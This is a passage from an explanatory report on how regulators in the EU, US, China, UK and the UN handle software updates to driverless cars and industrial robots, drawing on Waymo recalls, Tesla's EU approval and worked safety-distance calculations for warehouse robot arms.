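| The whole fleet for a week | 2 million | 67% | 45% |
| The whole fleet for seven and a half weeks | 15 million | 5% | 0.2% |

The version that is twice as dangerous would probably look as good as the safer one after a week on a tenth of the fleet.

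The same formula gives the mileage needed to rule out a rate of λ with 95% confidence, provided no crash occurs:

miles needed = −ln(0.05)/λ ≈ 3/λ

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation made the classic version of this argument in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was lower. At 2 million miles a week, that would take more than two and a half years. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. A company that updates its software every few weeks can't collect that much evidence about one version.

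Small stages are much better at measuring frequent problems than rare ones. Tesla claims that FSD version 15, which reached early-access users in November 2026, reduces critical interventions by a factor of 25. The Standard reported that analysts noted Tesla had not published the mileage behind this figure. But the claim would be easy to test. If 1,000 people each drove 30 miles a day, they would make about 25 critical interventions a day at version 14's rate of one per 1,200 miles, and about one a day with version 15 if Tesla is right. A day or two of driving would be enough to tell these rates apart, as long as the drivers on each version used similar roads and labelled interventions the same way.

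The formula also assumes that every mile carries the same risk. A million miles driven at night or during school holidays provide almost no evidence about a fault that appears only near school buses.

### The school-bus fault

Waymo had such a fault in 2025 and described it in a recall filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), published by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator. A recall of driverless cars can consist entirely of a software update.

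Waymo's cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing. Neither the old feature nor the new prediction method was obviously dangerous on its own. Waymo's release review covers compliance with traffic rules, but it did not catch the fault.

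Releasing the software gradually didn't expose the fault either. Waymo had deployed it broadly by mid-September, and the first event it later linked to the fault came on 22 September. Police and other authorities issued 12 related citations between 25 September and 14 November, roughly one for every 1.2 million miles the fleet drove. At that rate, a stage of 200,000 miles would have had an 85% chance of producing no citation.

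Field monitoring recorded the first event, and Waymo's engineers found the cause in October. On 30 October, a committee responsible for the working fleet's safety decided to send out a fix ahead of the normal schedule. The first cars received it on 5 November, 44 days after the first known event, and the last on 17 November. Staging the fix guarded against a possible mistake in the new code, but it left some cars with a known fault for up to 12 more days. The last of the 12 citations came during that period.

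The fault first appeared in the August release, so returning to earlier software might have removed it sooner. Doing so would also have removed two months of other changes, some of which may have improved safety. The filing lists no restriction on driving near school buses while engineers prepared the fix. Austin's school district had counted 19 illegal passes and asked Waymo to stop operating during school drop-off and pick-up hours, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school buses* (2025).

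In December, Waymo's chief safety officer told KSAT that the fix had made the cars better than human drivers in this respect. A month later, in the January incident in Austin, a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then prompted a remote assistant to say whether this was a school bus with active signals, and the assistant wrongly answered "No". The car drove past the bus, as the five human drivers did. No software update to the car's predictions could have corrected that answer. TÜV SÜD's favourable audit of Waymo's remote assistance, announced two months before the incident, had examined training and working practices, which cannot guarantee that every reply is correct.

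In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, because most of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The count alone doesn't prove that the fix failed, because the period after the fix was much longer than the two months before it and the fleet was growing. Incidents per school-bus encounter would be a fairer comparison.

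### Flooded roads and closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025, at first to a limited number of passengers (CBS News, *Waymo robotaxis begin using freeways in San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix*). Before the launch, one of its engineering directors said that construction and police activity could be different on freeways (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*), so Waymo knew about the type of hazard that later caused trouble.

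In April 2026, six Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its operations handled closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. The software had failed to recognise the construction zone or had given more weight to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, began installing new software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June. These dates come from its recall filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers systems dating back to March 2022. Going back one release would not have helped, because earlier software had the same fault and the cars had only recently started driving where the fault mattered.

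The new software did not solve the problem. According to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, Waymo recorded eight more cases of cars entering closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. It narrowed the conditions for freeway driving on 6 November, but three more cars entered a coned-off work area on 9 November, and it tightened the limits again over the next two days. One car had also tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic.

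California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV said the latest incidents had happened after Waymo's corrective work and despite an earlier restriction, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo then stopped freeway rides nationwide. It had no permanent fix for the closed-lane fault when it filed a recall on 19 November, The Straits Times reported in *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

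A recall over flooded roads followed a similar course. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car encountered a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. That same day, Waymo limited where its cars could go as a first remedy, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

Waymo filed another recall on 19 November over a crash on 8 May. A Waymo car had stopped when a police officer directing traffic signalled it to, but passing vehicles then hid the officer from view. The car moved off without permission and hit another vehicle, according to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*. A test in which the officer stayed visible would have missed this fault, because the car responded correctly to the signal but didn't stay stopped once the officer was hidden. Waymo completed the update on 6 November, six months after the crash and before it filed the recall.

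Waymo could restrict its cars within a day or two, but repairing the software took weeks or months. A developer that can stop its cars from driving on one type of road or in one kind of weather can therefore respond usefully even when it has no fix and no safe older version.

### Reconciling the recalls with the crash record

Waymo reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers and 95% fewer serious ones, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026).

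The recalls are consistent with that record because, of the faults described here, only the one involving the police officer led to a reported collision. The others hardly affect a crash count, so a good count could not have revealed them.

The two freeway recalls list 24 cases of cars entering closed lanes or construction zones, none of which caused a collision. If the cases were independent, 24 would be too few to rule out a collision in almost one case out of eight, and the people at risk would include road workers on foot. California's order fits both kinds of evidence, since it took Waymo's driverless cars off the freeways but let them keep carrying passengers on city streets.

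## When must a regulator approve a changed vehicle?

California's DMV barred Waymo's cars from freeways only after the cars had entered closed lanes. Regulators can also act earlier by requiring approval before a manufacturer installs changed software in any car. European authorities require this approval for some changes, while US federal law leaves decisions about driving software to the manufacturer.

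Europe uses type approval, in which an authority must approve a vehicle design before the manufacturer can sell vehicles that match it. In the United States, manufacturers declare that their own vehicles meet the rules, which is called self-certification. Software updates complicate type approval because cars that people already own may no longer match the approved design after an update.

### The UN rules of June 2026

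On 24 June 2026, WP.29, the UN forum for vehicle rules, adopted worldwide rules for automated driving systems, which do all of the driving while switched on. The rules come in two versions because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 is under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise one another's type approvals, and the parallel Global Technical Regulation (GTR) is under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States. Regulation No. 185 covers cars, buses, trucks and some light four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules.

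A co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 that the rules depend less on strict tests with pass marks than on how a company manages safety, argues that its vehicles are safe and monitors them. His remarks appear in session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026).

The manufacturer needs an audited safety management system that covers the driving system's whole life, UN News (2026) reports. The manufacturer must also write a safety case. The driving system must pose no unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a competent and careful human, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

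According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the evidence must combine simulation, track tests and tests on real roads. Manufacturers must show that their simulators are credible, and the draft rules also covered the qualifications of the people who work on the simulators. The draft let each country decide whether its authorities would run their own confirmatory tests. Once the vehicles are in service, the manufacturer must monitor them, report serious events and send periodic reports.

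Waymo and Aurora already do much of this. The main difference is that under type approval an outside authority assesses the safety case before the vehicle goes on sale.

Regulation No. 185 will take effect around 30 January 2027 unless more than a fifth of treaty members object. The United Nations (2026) sent them formal notice on 30 July, which gave them six months to do so. A UN official also gave January 2027 as the expected date, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Some reports gave the wrong date, including Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, which put the regulation's entry into force about a month away.

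The GTR becomes law in a country only when that country adopts it. Each country is expected to start a process for adopting some or all of it, and a country that decides it cannot must explain why in writing, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

A UN type approval applies to a described vehicle type, so the rules need a procedure for changes. For example, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers driver-assistance systems, has sections on identifying software, modifying a vehicle type and extending its approval. In the usual UN procedure, the manufacturer reports the modification to the authority, which can accept it under the existing approval, extend the approval after further checks, or require a new one.

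For automated driving, countries are still discussing how large a change must be to require new checks. GlobalAutoRegs lists "System updates and thresholds" among the topics for the next round of UN talks, which has until January 2029 to deliver draft proposals. In March 2027, about two months after Regulation No. 185 is due to take effect, WP.29 may adopt guidance on interpreting the current rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

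### Which updates affect an approval?

UN Regulation No. 156, in force since 2021, covers vehicle software updates in general. It requires each manufacturer to have a software update management system, and an authority certifies that system for up to three years at a time. Before releasing an update, the manufacturer has to assess and record:

1. whether the update affects a type-approved system or any of the values used to approve it
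2. whether it adds, changes or switches on functions that the vehicle did not have when it was approved
3. whether it affects anything else that the vehicle needs to operate safely

If an update does not affect an approval, the manufacturer can record its reasoning and send the update without asking the authority. This would normally be the case for a new list of charging stations. If an update does affect an approval, as a change to an approved steering function could, the manufacturer must first go to the authority, which may extend the approval or require a new one.

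Regulation No. 156 also gives approved software an identification number, which changes when a modification leads to an extended or new approval. Inspectors can use the number to check whether a car has the approved software. Proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026) explains how companies can document their assessments, protect over-the-air updates and notify users, but it is not mandatory.

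The manufacturer first judges whether each update needs approval, so an authority that audits the process may never examine an update the company has classed as harmless. Learned driving software makes this judgment harder, because retraining could change how closely the car passes cyclists while leaving its sensors, top speed and operating conditions the same.

### Tesla and Article 39

The EU has had type-approval rules for the driving systems of fully automated vehicles since 2022 (European Commission, 2022). These rules don't cover Tesla's FSD because a person must supervise it. Some of FSD's functions also don't fit the existing rules for driver assistance.

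Tesla therefore used Article 39 of the EU's vehicle-approval regulation, which allows exemptions for new technology that conflicts with existing requirements if the manufacturer provides evidence that it is at least as safe. One country can grant a provisional approval for its own territory, and other countries can choose to accept it. For an approval to cover the whole EU, the European Commission must authorise it after a vote by the member states.

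The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, was the first to approve Tesla's driver-assistance system, on 10 April 2026. Italy later became the 12th country to allow it (Cook, *Tesla's driver-assist system wins provisional approval ahead of EU-wide vote*), and the 12 countries together have close to 30% of the EU's population. EU-wide approval needs votes from at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the population. Germany's transport minister also supports a fast approval (Stan, 2026, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software*). But even if Germany and all 12 countries voted in favour, they would represent just under half of the population. The vote could take place on 15 December (ETSC, 2026, *Q&A*).

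The European Transport Safety Council objects in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) that a committee meeting in private could allow hands-off driving across Europe based on one country's approval. If RDW missed a fault, every country that relied on its assessment could allow the same fault onto its roads.

In November, RDW also had to decide on a change to the approved system. Tesla's software let drivers set a margin of up to 50% above the speed limit, and Tesla asked to reduce the maximum to 10%. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that RDW approved the change on 3 November. The margin now returns to zero each time the car starts, and the system's name in the car becomes Tesla Assisted Driving.

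RDW checked how Tesla had made the changes and how the system behaved afterwards, and found no undesirable effect on the driving, according to Tesla Mag's *De +50 % à +10 %* (2026). It classed the changes as minor, so the original approval remained valid, and informed the nine other countries that had accepted that approval by then. RDW reviewed even a change that made the cars follow speed limits more closely before it reached them.

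### Self-certification in the United States

US federal law does not require NHTSA, the vehicle-safety regulator, to approve new driving software. Safety standards must be objective and measurable so that manufacturers can certify their own vehicles. The standards cover parts such as brakes and lights, but none includes a test of how well an automated system drives.

In June 2026, NHTSA proposed dropping the requirement for hand or foot brake controls in vehicles that no human will ever drive, while keeping the same stopping distances. NHTSA wrote that whether the software brakes at the right moment is "an independent question", according to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026). A company could therefore retrain the software that decides when to brake, and the brakes would still meet the standard.

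Companies need federal permission to depart from the existing standards. Zoox, whose robotaxis have no manual controls, applied in 2025 for an exemption from parts of eight standards so that it could charge for rides. NHTSA generally has to conclude that the vehicle would be at least as safe as one that complied, and that the exemption is in the public interest, before granting it.

For driving software, NHTSA mostly acts after something has gone wrong. Companies must report certain crashes to NHTSA. In May 2026, the agency opened an investigation into the driverless-car company Avride after crashes in Texas raised questions about how its software changes lanes and responds to vehicles and obstacles ahead. If a company or NHTSA finds a safety defect, the company must recall the vehicles, but it can send them a software fix without NHTSA's approval.

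NHTSA proposed a voluntary programme of closer oversight, AV STEP, but withdrew it in June 2026. Industry comments suggested that few companies would take part, and safety advocates thought a voluntary scheme was too weak. NHTSA is now updating its automated driving guidance, which is also voluntary.

The US delegation supported the GTR, but NHTSA would have to write new rules before any of it could bind US companies. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill in Congress, would direct NHTSA to write safety rules for automated vehicles but also limit states' power. Members of a House committee advanced the bill 12 to 11 in February 2026 (Smart Cities Dive, 2026).

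California also requires permits from its DMV to test and deploy driverless cars, and from its utilities commission to carry passengers. Waymo needs the DMV's approval to expand its operating area, even if its software hasn't changed, but its own Safety Board decides whether to use new software within the approved area and conditions. Waymo can therefore start carrying passengers in San Francisco with a retrained driving policy without getting a new permit.

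The DMV can also suspend or restrict a permit after an incident, as it did with Cruise and Waymo. Tesla's FSD needs no driverless permit in California as long as a person supervises it.

### China's rules on updates and public testing

In China, a 2022 notice from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology requires carmakers to file over-the-air updates with the ministry. If an update doesn't affect safety, energy use, emissions or theft protection, the carmaker can send it after filing. If it does, the carmaker must also submit evidence that the vehicle still meets the rules. If such an update changes any approved technical values, the carmaker must first update the vehicle's official approval.

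In China, the ministry must approve updates to automated driving at Level 3 or above. A Level 3 car drives itself but needs a person ready to take over, while a Level 4 car can reach a safe stop without that person. A retrained driving policy for a Level 4 robotaxi would need permission in China, but Waymo's board could approve the same kind of change in California.

In April 2025 the ministry also told carmakers that they could no longer use remote updates to test and improve driver-assistance features on customers' cars without approval, Reuters reported. The Chinese restriction covers the sort of testing that Tesla does in the United States through its early-access programme for FSD.

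China has since published GB 44721:2026, a mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles. It applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. China's representative told UN negotiators that the national rules build on the draft GTR and add more detailed requirements.

### The UK's Automated Vehicles Act

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving if it can drive itself safely and legally. The government must also set safety principles that aim for these vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company, called the authorised self-driving entity, takes responsibility for how the vehicle drives.

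After authorisation, the company must make sure that the vehicle still passes the self-driving test, including after software updates, and the government can change, suspend or withdraw the authorisation if it doesn't. The Act doesn't require a new authorisation for every update. Later regulations will determine when a company has to ask before making one. In 2025 the government said it planned to bring the full system into operation in the second half of 2027.

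### Systems that keep learning

According to GlobalAutoRegs, a draft from the UN's working group on artificial intelligence describes continuous learning as training that goes on while the system operates, and states that regulated vehicle safety systems do not learn this way in the field. If a company retrains such a system, the result is a new version, which the company must verify, validate and assess again, and deliver as a controlled update under Regulation No. 156.

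The draft describes how existing rules apply and adds no new prohibition. Still, it would be hard to reconcile with updates as frequent as those in the AgiBot robot fleets. If those robots were cars, each new set of weights would need its own assessment and controlled release.

To reduce this burden, the Netherlands proposed in October 2026 that authorities regulate a company's AI management system, which would cover its data, model development, testing, change control and monitoring. According to GlobalAutoRegs, this would avoid the need to approve model updates again. Companies could release improvements faster, but the authority would be relying on a good process to produce good versions. Waymo's detailed review process, for example, missed the school-bus fault.

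Japan has raised a related problem with end-to-end systems, in which one AI model handles the whole driving task from perception to decisions. It is hard to see how such a model reaches a decision, reproduce its behaviour or find the cause of a crash. Updates may also be hard to sort, because engineers who retrain the whole model to handle roadworks better can't assume that its behaviour at pedestrian crossings has stayed the same.

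### Approval, notification or action afterwards

The table shows the main control on each kind of change. Authorities with approval powers can also act after a problem.

| Where | Change | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Update that affects a type approval | Prior approval |
| EU | Update that does not affect one | Company's own assessment and records, which authorities can audit |
| US, federal | New driving software | Action after a problem |
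| US, federal | Vehicle that departs from an existing safety standard | Prior exemption |
| California | Larger area or wider conditions for driverless cars | Prior approval |
| California | New driverless software within the approved conditions | Company decision, with action after a problem |
| China | Update to Level 3 or Level 4 driving | Prior approval |
| China | Update that does not affect safety or other regulated performance | Notification |
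| UK, once the Act is fully in operation | New self-driving vehicle | Prior authorisation |
| UK, once the Act is fully in operation | Later software update | Continuing duty on the company; further rules to come |

### Does prior approval delay safety fixes?

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and driverless-car developers in the United States, argues that long reviews would delay technology that improves safety. It supported adopting the GTR but opposed a US system in which the government must approve a safety case before deployment. It also warned that extensive paperwork can freeze a design and slow regular updates. Instead, it wants NHTSA to audit companies' documents and concentrate on monitoring vehicles after release.

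Tesla makes this argument more emotionally. Elon Musk told shareholders that "lives are at stake" in the European approval process, according to Clubic's *Tesla met la pression sur les régulateurs européens*. Tesla has also said that Europe's 53 daily road deaths are largely avoidable and that bureaucracy is holding back the benefit.

Delaying approval leads to more deaths only if the new software is safer, and Tesla's European study doesn't show that it is. The study had no data on fatal crashes. It compared cars using FSD under the supervision of Tesla engineers with Teslas driven by their owners, on measures such as horn use, turn signals and hard braking. Seven road-safety researchers examined the studies Tesla had given to European authorities, and none found proof that FSD saves lives.

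The opposite argument is that without prior review, the public becomes part of the test. Brooks (2026) made a version of this argument to Congress for the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objecting that the draft SELF DRIVE Act would allow commercial deployment without public notice or "even minimal safety evaluation by federal authorities". He was discussing whole vehicles, but an update can raise the same concern, because passengers and pedestrians may encounter a new fault before any regulator knows about it.

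Delaying a good update can cause as many crashes as releasing a bad one. Suppose a fleet drives 2 million miles a week and a fix would reduce serious crashes from two per 5 million miles to one. A four-week review would delay the fix for 8 million miles, leading to about 1.6 extra serious crashes. A bad update that doubled the rate from one to two would also cause about 1.6 extra crashes if the company took four weeks to notice. If all updates were like these two, review would prevent crashes overall only if the bad updates it stopped outnumbered the good ones it delayed.

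Authorities can improve that balance by reviewing urgent fixes first or by letting companies send small repairs without a new approval, as Regulation No. 156 already allows when a repair doesn't affect an existing approval. Companies can also restrict their cars while they wait, as Waymo did on freeways. Restrictions reduce the harm from a delay but not the inconvenience.

Review must also be able to find faults that the company missed. The Alliance argues that no authority yet has the technical capacity to assess safety cases as deeply as the draft GTR expects. If so, the better remedy may be to build that capacity, but until then a review could delay good updates and still let bad ones through. RDW could check a lower speed margin fairly easily, but would find it much harder to check a retrained driving model that behaves slightly differently on every street.

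## What do the rules require when an industrial robot's policy changes?

A warehouse that retrains its bottle-packing arms usually doesn't need anyone's permission. Industrial robots have no equivalent of the type approval that cars need in Europe. Most manufacturers declare for themselves that their machines are safe, and EU law requires an outside assessment only for some kinds of equipment, including certain learned safety systems. The rules for updating a robot can therefore differ greatly depending on whether the update changes one of those safety systems.

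### Manufacturer, integrator and employer

Up to three companies share responsibility for a factory robot. The manufacturer builds the arm and its controller. The integrator combines them with a gripper, sensors and guards to make a working cell, and the employer runs the cell with people nearby.

ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, follows this division. In the 2025 edition, Part 1 covers the robot and Part 2 covers the finished cell and its use, including the guidance on shared workspaces that used to be in ISO/TS 15066. The US standard, ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, adopts both parts, and its developers planned a third part for companies that use robots.

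All three companies have to assess risks: they identify what could hurt someone, estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, and reduce the risk where necessary. After a change, the company that made it normally has to revisit the assessment:

| Who changes the policy | What that company should reassess |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer, through a software update | The robot, and the safety information that integrators and employers rely on |
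| Integrator, when adapting the cell | The whole cell, including the gripper, the objects and people's access |
| Employer, by retraining on site | The cell as people actually use it; some changes also bring the manufacturer's legal duties |

One company can have several of these roles. Under EU law, a warehouse operator that builds a robot for its own use counts as the manufacturer and must meet the safety requirements before using it. The law exempts machines built specially for research and used temporarily in laboratories.

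The standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. In the United States, the workplace-safety agency OSHA has no standard specific to robots, but employers have a general duty to protect workers from recognised hazards. A published standard can help show that a hazard was recognised. A customer can also require compliance with R15.06 in a purchase contract.

In the EU, if a manufacturer follows a harmonised standard, its machine is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the EU has officially recognised for this purpose. The manufacturer can use a different solution if its technical file shows that the solution is safe enough. No harmonised standards for AI in machinery existed by August 2026, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a summary from a French occupational risk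 body. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises that manufacturers must still assess the risks, using current technical standards and scientific knowledge.

### When an outside body must assess a machine

The EU's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. Amendments in July 2026 did not change that date. Shops and dealers can keep selling machines that reached the market under the old rules.

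The Machinery Regulation has three levels of assessment:

- **Most machines**, including ordinary robot arms. The manufacturer assesses the machine and declares that it meets the requirements.
- **Machines and components in Part B of a special list**, including separately sold devices that detect people. The manufacturer can assess these itself only if it follows harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to carry out assessments.
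- **Machines and components in Part A of the list.** These always need a notified body. Part A includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and similar safety systems built into a machine.

For a built-in system, the outside assessment covers only that system. A robot with a learned person detector could therefore need a notified body to assess the detector, while its manufacturer assesses the rest.

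The Machinery Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it's unclear whether the term covers a detector whose weights stay fixed after installation. Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that it does, because the detector's behaviour evolved during training. Intertek's list of affected systems includes pre-trained neural networks and policies that learned by trial and error, even if they no longer learn. Intertek sells assessments, so a broad reading would bring it business.

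The law's recitals, its introductory explanations, support both readings. One recital in the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023) excludes software "incapable of learning or evolving" that only carries out programmed functions. A frozen network can't learn at work, which favours the narrower reading. But another recital gives opacity and dependence on data as reasons for outside assessment, and a frozen network has both. The European Commission's guide to the regulation may clarify the question. IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety company, reported that the Commission planned to publish the guide in the fourth quarter of 2026.

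Whether a frozen detector counts as self-evolving matters most when the detector is built into a robot. If it doesn't count, the robot's manufacturer could assess it without outside help. A detector sold separately is already in Part B, so its manufacturer would need a notified body anyway unless harmonised standards fully covered it.

### What counts as a substantial modification

The old directive gave little guidance on when a modified machine needed a new assessment. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated*, national bodies, manufacturers, integrators and outside experts had to judge for themselves. Under the new definition, a change is a substantial modification only if it meets all four of these conditions:

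1. Someone makes the change, physically or digitally, after the machine has gone on sale or into use.
2. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
3. It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
4. It requires either new guards or protective devices that involve altering the existing safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

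Anyone who makes such a change as part of their work takes on the manufacturer's duties for the affected machinery. They must assess the risks, prepare the technical documents and declare that the machine meets the requirements. If the machine or one of its systems is on the special list, they may also need a notified body. They don't have to retest machines in the same production line that the change doesn't affect.

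A planned update is never a substantial modification, but the manufacturer can't avoid scrutiny by merely writing "future updates" in the manual. According to the recitals, the manufacturer's original risk assessment should cover the software updates it foresees and the risks from any intended change in the machine's behaviour. For example, an assessment of new bottle shapes would cover few of the risks of an update that taught the arm to handle knives.

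The fourth condition leaves a gap, because a retrained policy could make a robot more dangerous without requiring a new guard or stronger parts. Such a change would not be a substantial modification, even though it met the first three conditions, so it would not trigger a new conformity assessment under this rule. The employer would still have to deal with the added risk under workplace-safety law.

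### How the AI Act applies to machinery

The EU's AI Act originally applied its requirements for high-risk AI directly to machinery, alongside the machinery rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, ended most of this overlap. The Commission must now add matching AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

The new requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, training data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy, quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. EUROGIP notes that the requirements' practical effect will depend on what the Commission writes. Until machinery standards for AI are available, manufacturers can use the AI Act's harmonised standards to show they meet the corresponding machinery requirements.

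The 2026 law also clarifies that an AI system counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health or safety. Systems used solely for non-safety purposes, such as automation, efficiency or quality control, do not count unless they meet that test. Whether a grasping policy counts can depend on the robot's other safeguards. A bad grasp could injure a worker, but it may only break a bottle if a separate system reliably stops the arm before it can reach anyone.

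### Retraining the grasping policy

Suppose the bottle-packing arms work without fences. Each arm has a runtime safeguard called a speed-and-separation system. A learned detector finds people in camera images, and a separate safety controller limits the arm's speed or stops it when someone comes too close. A notified body has certified the system.

The safety controller uses a minimum distance based on the method in ISO/TS 15066:

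S = v_h(t_r + t_s) + v_r t_r + d_s + C + Z

Here *v_h* is the person's walking speed and *v_r* is the robot arm's speed towards the person. The system takes time *t_r* to react, and the robot arm then takes time *t_s* and distance *d_s* to stop. *C* allows for the person's hand or arm reaching into the area before the system detects it, and *Z* allows for errors in the measured positions.

Suppose the person walks at 1.6 metres per second and the arm moves at its limit of 1 metre per second. The system reacts in 0.1 seconds, and the arm stops in 0.3 seconds over 0.15 metres. If *C* and *Z* add 0.3 metres between them, then

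S = 1.6 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.3 = 1.19 metres

The warehouse now retrains the grasping policy to hold wet bottles by the neck. The new policy may command different or faster movements, but the safety controller still enforces the same speed limit and separation distance. None of the quantities in the formula changes, so the certificate still describes the safety system in use. Because the arm needs no new guards, the update isn't a substantial modification, even if the manufacturer never planned it, and nobody outside the warehouse has to approve it.

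The warehouse must still check for dangers that the separation system doesn't control. If the new policy makes the arm lift two bottles at once, the extra weight could increase the arm's stopping distance. The policy could also make the arm swing bottles so fast that they slip out and fly past the 1.19-metre boundary. The Machinery Regulation requires control systems to prevent a machine from dropping or throwing what it holds.

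The legal position could depend on which guard the warehouse adds. If it puts up a fixed plastic screen to catch flying bottles, it leaves the safety control system alone, so the update still doesn't meet the fourth condition. If it installs a door that stops the arm when someone opens it, it has to connect the door to the safety control system. The update could then count as a substantial modification if the manufacturer hadn't planned it.

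### Retraining the person detector

Now suppose the warehouse keeps the grasping policy and replaces the person detector with a retrained version. The new detector recognises more people in dim light but takes 0.1 seconds longer to process each image. The required distance becomes

S = 1.6 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.2 + 0.15 + 0.3 = 1.45 metres

If the controller kept using a distance of 1.19 metres, the arm could still be moving when a person reached it. A larger distance would solve that problem, but it wouldn't help if the detector missed someone kneeling behind a crate, because the controller can only keep the arm away from people who have been detected.

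This update changes the evidence supporting the certificate. Whether the update needs new approval depends partly on who retrained the detector and how the notified body assessed it.

In an EU type-examination, the notified body examines the design and a sample, then issues a certificate that lasts up to five years. The manufacturer must report any modification that may affect compliance with the safety requirements, and the notified body must approve it as an addition to the certificate. New weights for a person detector would almost certainly count as such a modification, and the manufacturer would need to demonstrate any claimed improvement.

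A manufacturer can instead choose full quality assurance. The notified body then approves and audits the company's process for design, manufacture and testing. The company must report planned changes to that process, but the Machinery Regulation doesn't explicitly require separate approval for each new design. If the approved process already covered retraining and testing, the manufacturer might be able to release the new detector without another approval. The Dutch proposal for regulating AI in cars would work similarly.

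If the warehouse retrained the detector without the manufacturer's involvement, it might have made a substantial modification. If the new version misses more people and the warehouse has to connect a laser scanner to the safety controller to compensate, the change meets all four conditions and the warehouse takes on the manufacturer's duties. If further retraining would fix the problem without a new protective device, the fourth condition may not be met. Even then, the warehouse could no longer rely on the original certificate to show that its detector works.

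A robot that retrained its own detector overnight would face a stricter rule. The manufacturer must set the limits of safety functions in its risk assessment. The control system must prevent the machine or its operators from changing settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, including while the machine is learning. Automatically installing a new detector without first testing it thoroughly would be hard to justify under this rule.

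The Machinery Regulation also requires records that would help investigators after a bad update. Machines must be able to log each new version of their safety software, and the log must cover five years. Self-evolving machines must be able to record data about the decisions of software-based safety systems and keep it for a year.

### Standards for AI in safety functions

Engineers can assess a conventional safety system with established methods such as ISO 13849-1, which grades safety functions by how often they may fail dangerously. Performance level d, which is common for robot safety functions, allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Engineers usually show that a function meets this limit by combining the failure rates of its parts with a review of the design.

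That method doesn't work well for a learned person detector, which can miss someone even when all its parts are working. Testing alone would take too long. By the same formula as for driverless mileage, engineers would need about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure to be 95% confident of meeting the limit, which is more than 340 years for one arm running day and night.

In 2024, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on this problem. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can assess the first with existing safety standards, while the second needs additional methods. No known set of methods is enough for the third. A detector that is too complex to inspect might still belong in the second class if engineers can limit where it operates, monitor its outputs and use a simpler backup.

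ISO/IEC TS 22440, still in draft in 2025, is meant to turn this work into requirements, with further parts for guidance and examples. The requirements could give manufacturers and notified bodies a shared basis for judging a retrained detector. But they would be voluntary, and following them would not automatically create a legal presumption of conformity with the Machinery Regulation.

### Humanoids and other balancing robots

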